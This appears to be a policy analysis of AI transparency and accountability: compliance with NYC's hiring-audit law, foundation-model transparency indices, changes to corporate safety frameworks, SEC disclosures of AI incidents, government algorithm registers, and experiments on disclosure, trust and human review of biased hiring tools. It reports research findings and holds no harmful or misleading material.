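Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits and notices. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found, then emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

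| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers published both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. The students often struggled to distinguish bias audits from privacy notices, diversity reports and other audits. One employer published its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered by the law.

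These percentages don't describe New York employers in general. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, along with large internship providers and some employers the researchers had identified in a pilot study. The law also lets employers send notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

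If the students found no audit from an employer, the employer may have been breaking the law, but it may also have had no such tool, decided that its tool wasn't covered, or published the audit somewhere they didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm compliance but can't establish a violation.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, so the 14 audits found among them don't establish a compliance rate. If 20 employers used covered tools, 70% of those had published an audit, but if 200 did, only 7% had.

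The employers' replies didn't settle whether a missing audit meant a violation. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some were surely right. Another company used tools covered by the law elsewhere but, in order to comply, did not use them for jobs in New York City. The law changed what that company did, but someone counting audits could not tell this from a violation.

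Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant who sues. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may be fair, but in a companion study several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. This evidence is anecdotal, but it would help explain why so few of the published ratios are low.

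Any law that lets companies decide whether it covers them will have this problem unless it makes them record the decision where an inspector can see it. The EU AI Act also lets providers decide that a system is exempt, but it requires them to document their reasoning and register the system. New York could similarly ask employers for a short public statement that names the tool and explains why the law doesn't cover it. Some employers would write misleading statements, but a regulator would have a list to sample from and would find it easier to prove that a statement is false than to work out why one is missing.

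Covering more uses of AI in hiring would also help. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two newer state laws, neither of which requires a bias audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI for covered employment purposes, whatever weight they give it, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so it will probably have the same problem as New York's law, which also depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool.

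### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues studied the audits that employers, vendors and auditors published. They searched repeatedly from July 2023, which took hundreds of hours, and analysed all 44 reports they had found by early November 2024. These reports covered 116 audits, each concerning a particular tool and type of job.

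Checks of New York City's hiring law found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how many companies violate the law, because much of that software may not be covered and not every company hires in the city.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure counts audits, while the earlier study's nine out of 386 counts individual ratios. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios, and if each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would still include at least one. Small groups will produce some of these low ratios by chance, so the 53% doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race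 and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Missing information is a bigger obstacle. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city doesn't let auditors guess an applicant's race or sex. To see how much the missing information could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratio each group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it.

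Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, if the tool rejected them all (40 of 150 women selected, or 27%), to 1.2, if it selected them all (90 of 150, or 60%).

On this assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even then, the true ratios would be below 0.8 only if the tool had treated the unknown applicants much worse than the known ones. The calculation shows how little some audits establish, but it doesn't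 estimate how many tools are biased.

Other faults are harder to excuse:

- About 16% of reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The rules permit this when real data are insufficient, but at least one audit used randomly generated scores, which reveal nothing about how the tool treats anybody.
- In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That is impossible under the city's definition, which divides by the highest rate.
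- The date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires, was missing from 86% of audits.
- The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires a new audit every year of use.

The last figure is ambiguous in the same way as a missing audit, because some employers may have stopped using the tool. Employers also sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that such laws require a central public archive and a standard format. Both seem like little work compared with the hundreds of hours the researchers spent searching.

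Pooling made many reports hard to interpret because readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses. The rules may well allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably expect its audit to cover its own hiring.

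### The State Comptroller's check

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His office's December 2025 report called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

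The figure of 17 counts potential violations, and one company may account for several, so it doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The companies also weren't typical. The department took them from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so they had at least tried to comply. The comparison is good evidence that the department's reviews were weak, but it can't show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

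The department relied mainly on complaints, and most complaints probably never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls were misdirected. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, especially since applicants seldom know which software rejected them.

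Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department, told the City Council in June 2025 that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). That is a fair complaint about the politicians who assigned it the job. But the city's technology office was available to help, and the Comptroller found that the department hadn't consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

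### What the city has changed since

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to investigate why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt report that it also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the way it had looked was unlikely to reveal any.

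Those answers came from the previous city administration. Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

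The rules themselves show less sign of change. Some vendors' websites claim that the city amended Local Law 144 in June 2026 and imposed penalties under it in late 2025. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page on the law, mentioned neither in late August 2026. The page was outdated, since it still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, but an amendment would be an odd omission. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) concerns automated hiring tools, but it only orders a study of how they affect the city's own employees.

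Unlike the students and researchers, Levine's department can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale. These could show whether an employer uses a tool and how much weight it gives to the scores. Sending them to a random sample of large employers with no published audit would give the first real estimate of how many are breaking the law.

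## What companies and governments publish, and what they leave out

Outsiders have found few bias audits from New York's employers, but AI developers and governments publish a good deal about their AI, and researchers have begun to count what they leave out. These counts don't measure whether a company's disclosures are accurate or how carefully it tests its models.

### One hundred questions for 13 companies

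*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores the developers of general-purpose models on how much they tell the public. It uses 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model and gives one point for each yes. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

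The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write their own reports. The team compiled reports on six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. For each company, the agent found useful information that people had missed on an average of 13 questions, and missed information that people had found on an average of eight. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. Each company could then respond to its draft score.

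Ten companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply. One said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

The average score was 41. IBM got 95, followed by two smaller companies, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. (The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the higher figures fit the published average.)

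| Topic | Average share of points | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies scored nothing |
| Use of the model | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model |
| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount used for training |
| Impact | 29% | Questions include who the largest business and government customers are |
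| Sources of the training data | 31% | Only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies published risk tests when they released the model |
| Release | 69% | Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes |
| Acceptable use | 69% | Every company listed permitted and prohibited uses |

All 13 companies state what customers may not do with their models, but only two disclose how much computing power they used for training. The vendor in the hiring example needs that figure to apply the EU's one-third test.

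Companies also publish more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four published risk tests at release. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data.

### Did companies really become less open?

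The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined, but it relies on the same scores, so it is not independent confirmation. The latest edition listed on the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), is from December 2025.

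The average fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures cover different questions and different companies. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others became harder. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also received scores for the first time, and they averaged 22.

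Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in the second. For the eight whose exact change Wan and colleagues report, the average fell from about 53 to 47, a drop of six points rather than 17. IBM gained 31 points, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. Anyone could download Mistral's main model in 2024, but its main model in 2025 was closed, so part of its fall reflects a different product.

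A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into answering. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 Anthropic and Mistral left this to the researchers. Companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects real differences in openness. On six questions that outsiders could easily check, such as whether the company had released its code, the self-reporting companies averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, though this gap is much smaller than the one in the total scores. Companies' responses to their draft scores added almost ten points on average, more than the six-point fall.

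The individual facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline in openness. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions from training its model, and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Several important developers have clearly become more secretive about specific information, but the index can't show that the industry as a whole became 30% less open.

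Companies also earn points for good paperwork. For the first time, the researchers gave companies a sample answer to each question, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the samples' format. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. This is reasonable because readers learn whom to ask, but the amount of energy used remains unpublished.

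A score of zero is just as hard to interpret, because a company without a policy to protect whistleblowers gets the same score as one that keeps its policy private. A high score, like a long system card, doesn't show that a model ranks job applicants fairly.

### Who published a training-data summary?

The EU requires model companies to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They used search engines and AI search tools, and read companies' legal pages, technical reports and model pages. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

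They found four summaries from smaller developers, including Hugging Face and a Swiss public research initiative. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the official template but did not claim to be the required summary.

The duty already applied to new models, and many large companies had released some by then, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. The search shows how the largest companies treated the duty before the AI Office could penalise them for ignoring it. The companies may have published summaries since.

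Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on 242 points. The Swiss summary did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These grades measure how well a developer filled in the template. To reward extra detail, Blankvoort and colleagues scored optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a summary could meet the law and still lose marks. One developer lost marks for listing its datasets in a separate paper instead of in the summary. A researcher would have little trouble finding that list, but a novelist checking for her own books might miss it. The evaluators did not compare the summaries with the training data, so a summary that left out an embarrassing source could still have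 earned an A.

The developers that published early may also have faced less risk in doing so. The image company Bria, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, so it risked little by disclosing what it used. Companies fighting copyright lawsuits have more reason to wait.

### Safety frameworks that change quietly

The largest developers have been more willing to publish their safety frameworks for severe risks. Twelve companies have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and only a minority cover risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. The frameworks also differ in where they set danger thresholds and how often they require testing.

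A published promise is of limited use if the company can weaken it without anyone noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every surviving public version of the 12 companies' frameworks, along with each company's published account of its revisions. He then traced 710 commitments across versions and checked whether a reader of that account would have learned of each important change.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts "will" test every model for biological risks, then changes "will" to "may" in the next version. If the company announces that it has relaxed its commitment to outside testing, the change counts as announced. If it announces only that it has "updated its approach to outside testing", readers can tell which part of the framework changed, but not that the commitment is weaker. Zhu's strict measure counts this second case as silent, but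 his lenient measure does not.

Under the strict measure, 64% of important changes were silent, and under the lenient one, 30% were. Three-quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment, though this includes changes that weakened a commitment in one respect and strengthened it in another. Of the weakenings, 70% were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

Some changes probably go unannounced by accident, because the person who writes the announcement knows what the company meant to change but may not notice that someone also reworded another sentence. But such accidents should hide improvements about as often as weakenings. Weakenings go unannounced more often, which suggests that companies prefer to announce good news.

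The figures call for some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu, who also designed the coding rules, reviewed 244 of the 710 results individually, and no one else coded the results independently. His corrections mostly reclassified changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered the lenient figure.

California requires large developers to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change, and companies that signed the EU's code must send updates to the AI Office. Neither California nor the code requires a list of what changed, so a company could justify its new approach without telling readers which promises it dropped.

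An easy remedy would be to publish a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and addition, as Anthropic has done for each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. In a separate document on legal compliance, Anthropic lists the changes between four versions but has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the list. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Developers also changed the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same name.

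### Comparing warnings with what went wrong

Another way to judge disclosure is to check whether companies warned about the kinds of harm their systems later caused. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the reports that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These reports must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company that misleads investors can face legal claims.

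The researchers took 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and identified who had provided or deployed each system. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 of these companies. They labelled the incidents and the warnings in the filings using a standard list of 24 risk types, such as discrimination, privacy violations and security weaknesses. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

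| Outcome | Risk type disclosed beforehand? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which counts as covered because filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk. Changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. No filing mentioned that type of harm, so this incident counts as missed.

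Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They covered only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

AI models did most of the labelling, but the main checks are reassuring. A person labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings and agreed closely with the model. Two coders independently reviewed a sample of 94 cases counted as covered, and in 89 of them both found that the matched passage described the harm that occurred.

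The researchers also tested whether the pattern could result simply from how many risks each company lists. They randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year 1,000 times. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance about 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms, but they actually warned about 62% and 1%.

The overall figure of 50% depends on how finely one sorts the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the missed share falls to 42%. If any warning about any AI harm counts, it falls to 26%. The contrast between system failures and social harms is more robust, and it remains large among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds.

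### Risks to investors and harms to everyone else

This contrast arises because investors want to know about risks that could cost a company money. If a car's driver-assistance system causes crashes, the manufacturer faces lawsuits and recalls. If a search engine deprives small newspapers of readers, society may lose a great deal while the company loses nothing. Accountants call the first kind of risk financially material. Some reformers want companies to report on "double materiality", which would also cover their effects on other people, even when those effects cost the companies nothing.

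Missing an incident therefore does not necessarily break the law. Some incidents may also be too small to interest investors. One misleading picture in Google's search results, for example, makes no difference to Alphabet's profits.

Hiring falls between the two kinds of harm, because a rejected applicant can sue. The researchers grouped discrimination with privacy, toxic content, employment effects and unsafe use. Companies missed 76% of incidents in that group before 2024 and 30% since. The filings had warned in advance about 58% of incidents when the company provided the system, but 24% when it only deployed one, as an employer does when it buys a CV tool.

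Across all kinds of harm, the share of incidents not covered by company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This drop can overstate the improvement in disclosure, because once a filing includes one sentence saying that the company's AI "may produce inaccurate or biased results", many later incidents count as covered. Almost half of the valid matches between incidents and warnings rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents.

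Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that fines could turn harms to the public into risks that investors care about. This might change companies' conduct, which matters more than their filings. A better filing would do little for the rejected applicant, who is unlikely to read it and would learn nothing from it about career gaps.

The study also leaves out most of the AI industry. Its incidents come largely from press reports, which favour large companies in English-speaking countries, and it covers only companies that file with the SEC. It therefore excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

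### What governments disclose about their own AI

Governments demand more openness from companies than from themselves. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026), researchers in 135 countries and territories completed questionnaires about policies and activity between November 2023 and September 2025. Of these countries, 58% had a framework that called for AI systems to be transparent or explainable, but only 18% had one that required the government to disclose its own systems, the lowest figure for any of the 17 policy areas.

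Even the 18% may overstate how much is published, because the index records what the rules require, not what officials disclose. Colombia is one of its best examples because a directive requires public bodies to state each system's purpose, data and developer. But the directive is dated 30 September 2025, the last day the index covers, so officials had not yet had time to follow it.

The index also found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that seriously threaten human rights, such as mass biometric surveillance. Canada and the Netherlands are among them, although Adams and colleagues praise both for their disclosure rules. They acknowledge that such uses may be easier to detect in open countries. A government that publishes nothing and has no free press can look better than one that keeps a register.

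Germany has no national algorithm register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) examined the two closest substitutes. One, MaKI (short for "marketplace of AI opportunities" in German), lists AI systems in public administration. The other presents 1,305 AI projects, with a focus on research and industry.

The researchers turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into a checklist and marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or "no access". The last category is useful because it distinguishes absent practices from those outsiders can't see, such as how a register's staff check the entries. The researchers acknowledge that the checklist gives every item equal weight, which is a weakness because a missing logo counts as much as the missing results of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

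MaKI listed 46 working systems in January 2025 and 115 in May 2026. It has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. Authorities filled in the fields about risks to people's rights inconsistently. Taking part is voluntary, and neither the Federal Criminal Police nor the Federal Police had entered anything. Peljto and colleagues cite credible reports that German police use AI, though their example concerns a state force.

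The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, shows that having a central website doesn't guarantee that municipalities will use it. Peljto and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Some may have had nothing to register, but probably not all. Only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Watchdogs and oversight bodies told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use to them.

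Nieuwenhuizen also found that, to complete an entry in the register, officials had to think about whether the system was justified, what law allowed it and how they were managing its risks. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". If she is right, an entry that nobody reads may still have done some good, and counting empty fields understates what a register achieves.

An empty DPIA field in MaKI could mean that the system posed too little risk to need an assessment, that the authority did one but kept it private, or that the authority broke the law by not doing one. A 2025 survey of 34 European registers recommended requiring authorities to give a reason for each blank field. This would help readers tell these cases apart, and officials would need to write only one sentence.

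## What controlled experiments show about assessments, notices and human review

Experiments can come closer than counts of published documents, which can't show whether an assessment, a notice or a human reviewer changes anything for the people an AI system affects. This is especially true if researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool or notice, so that the groups differ only by chance. Most recent experiments used volunteers making imaginary decisions.

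### A one-page card or a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short summary helps people use an assessment that someone else has written. Their card lists a system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and risk level under the EU AI Act, and gives a contact for complaints. They compared it with a full-length report on the same topics.

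The 235 participants, all US residents, each used the card for one supermarket system and the report for another, in random order. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. Participants then wrote an email for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the company using it, while developers and compliance specialists wrote to an ethics committee. Two of the researchers marked the emails out of five without knowing which document the writer had used.

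| Group | People | Average mark: report | Average mark: card | Time: report | Time: card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 65 | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance specialists | 65 | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 105 | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card raised marks by about 1.2 points overall, a large effect, and people finished sooner. But the marking scheme gave credit for covering risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which are roughly the card's headings, so someone who copied one item from each box would have scored well. The researchers who marked the emails had also helped to develop the card.

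The experiment still suggests that a council that published such a card would get more specific complaints. It doesn't show that the complaints would be right, because participants had no way to check the document.

### Help with finding the risks

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, looked at an earlier step, in which a team tries to think of everything that could go wrong. They ran ten workshops with 54 people in total. Six workshops were about a companion chatbot and four were about a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. In half of the ten workshops, the team could ask an AI assistant for hints, past incidents or help with grouping ideas.

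For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 242 benefits, risks and safeguards, compared with 163 for teams without it. Outside raters also judged the assisted teams' ideas more plausible. For the kidney system, the totals were 138 with the assistant and 98 without it, with little difference in quality. (The paper's text gives this increase as 22%, but the published counts make it 41%.) Much of the increase came from benefits and safeguards, as the number of risks rose only from 80 to 96 for the chatbot and from 42 to 46 for the kidney system.

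Govers and colleagues compared groups but don't mention assigning people to workshops at random, so the experiment may not have been randomised. They also tried several brainstorming methods, so each combination of system, method and AI help had only one workshop. One unusually talkative group could therefore account for much of a difference between combinations.

People who had used the assistant felt less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it to a friend, even though their teams had listed more of the chatbot's risks. Their confidence may be reasonable, because they had also thought of more safeguards, but it could equally mean that a pleasant assessment process makes people more willing to approve a bad product. One participant noticed that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

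Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tried to make assessments more concrete by matching a new product with past failures. Their tool compares the product's features, such as its technology, field and intended users, with those of 2,034 recorded incidents and shows the five closest. For a program that writes marketing emails, it returned a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler search based on similar wording returned one in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous challenge to a user.

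Twenty-one people, mostly graduate students and researchers who knew AI well, drew a plan for assessing a product, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plan higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity and rigour. But the study was not randomised and had no comparison group. Most people who spend another hour on a plan will think it has improved, and Tang and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the higher ratings to RiskLens.

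They also report that RiskLens's suggestions beat the simpler search's in 86% of comparisons. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and it had also produced the ratings on which they trained RiskLens. In a sample of 50 comparisons, a researcher made the same choice as GPT-4o 86% of the time, which is somewhat reassuring, although the researcher had helped design the tool.

None of the three studies tested whether people find a real fault. A researcher could test this by writing documents for a CV tool that marks down career gaps, including evidence of the fault in the test results, and giving a new aid to a randomly chosen half of the teams. If 30% of teams find the fault unaided and 50% find it with the aid, about 190 teams would be enough to detect the difference reliably. That would require many workshops, but individuals could do the same task online.

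### What disclosure does to trust

In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how disclosing AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's own account, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, such as by saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output.

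In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half, chosen at random, saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who knew about ChatGPT would be less trusting about 63% of the time. With so few participants, the true gap in average trust could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.82.

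The result may not carry over to routine work, because using a chatbot is especially objectionable when the task is writing a dismissal letter. But in written interviews from the same paper, 76 people also objected to a personnel manager using ChatGPT to shortlist applicants. One complained that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". The researchers continued only with people who had concerns, so the interviews show why people objected but not how common such objections are.

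Labels on AI-made content have less consistent effects. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) showed 40 readers political and lifestyle news with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. They found that not every disclosure lowers trust, though 40 people is a small sample for comparing so many versions. In a larger 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Nearly all of those who saw a label naming the author believed it, but they found the arguments about as persuasive as people who saw no such label.

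Trust is an odd measure of whether a legal notice works. Applicants who learn that a hiring tool marks down career gaps ought to trust it less. The notice works if they then ask for an explanation or a human review, or at least know who they can complain to, but these experiments didn't measure any of that. Employers in Colorado could soon provide some data if they count how many rejected applicants ask for a review under the new law.

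### The temptation to say nothing

These results give deployers a reason not to disclose their use of AI. The risk is that someone else reveals it, which damaged trust even more in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in an employer by 18 points out of 100 and exposure by someone else lowers it by 30. Staying silent then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 60%. Colleagues may spot a chatbot's style in a letter, but a rejected applicant can hardly tell that software ranked her CV, so the employer's chance of exposure is probably far lower than that.

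In the 2025 experiments, disclosing AI use reduced trust even when disclosure was mandatory, according to the technology magazine Verdict. The law therefore has to make staying silent riskier. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* suggests that a mandatory policy can work if exposure is a real threat. New York City's regulator checked so few companies that most employers there had little to fear.

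A compulsory notice that is weakly enforced may be worse for honest employers than no rule. Applicants who expect every employer that uses AI to say so will assume that a silent employer doesn't use it. An employer that sends the notice then loses some trust, while a rival that breaks the law by staying silent seems more humane. If nearly every employer complied, applicants would see the notice so often that they might stop holding it against any particular company. The experiments can't settle this because they compared people who disclosed their use of AI with people who didn't. They did not compare universal disclosure with current practice.

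### Do reviewers catch a biased tool?

The EU's duty of human oversight assumes that a competent person with enough authority will notice when a system goes wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *No Thoughts Just AI*, with 528 people screening CVs. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the quality of the competing CVs and used names and club memberships to suggest each candidate's race. All the candidates were men.

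Each participant was assigned to do the task without AI, with AI recommendations that treated both racial groups equally, with moderately biased recommendations, and with severely biased ones. The severe version recommended candidates from only one group. The moderate version either copied or reversed preferences that the researchers had measured in real language models. For well-paid jobs, for instance, the real models preferred White to Black candidates about 84% of the time.

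Without AI, or with an even-handed version of it, people chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When the AI was biased, they favoured the group it recommended up to 90% of the time. They matched the moderate bias and resisted the severe bias only slightly, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand could increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the job's racial stereotype by 13%.

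The participants' behaviour was understandable. When several candidates are equally good, following the recommendation doesn't lower the quality of the shortlist, and a single biased shortlist looks much like a fair one. Suppose a tool must pick two of four equally good candidates, two men and two women. A fair tool will pick both men one time in six. The odds of it doing so for five vacancies in a row are about one in 7,800, but a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time won't notice that pattern without keeping a tally.

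Professionals did no better in a European experiment, in which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system programmed to be fair and others an ordinary one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. The fair system led to decisions with less gender bias, which supports Article 9's rule that safeguards should start with the design. Participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the European Commission, whose research service ran the study.

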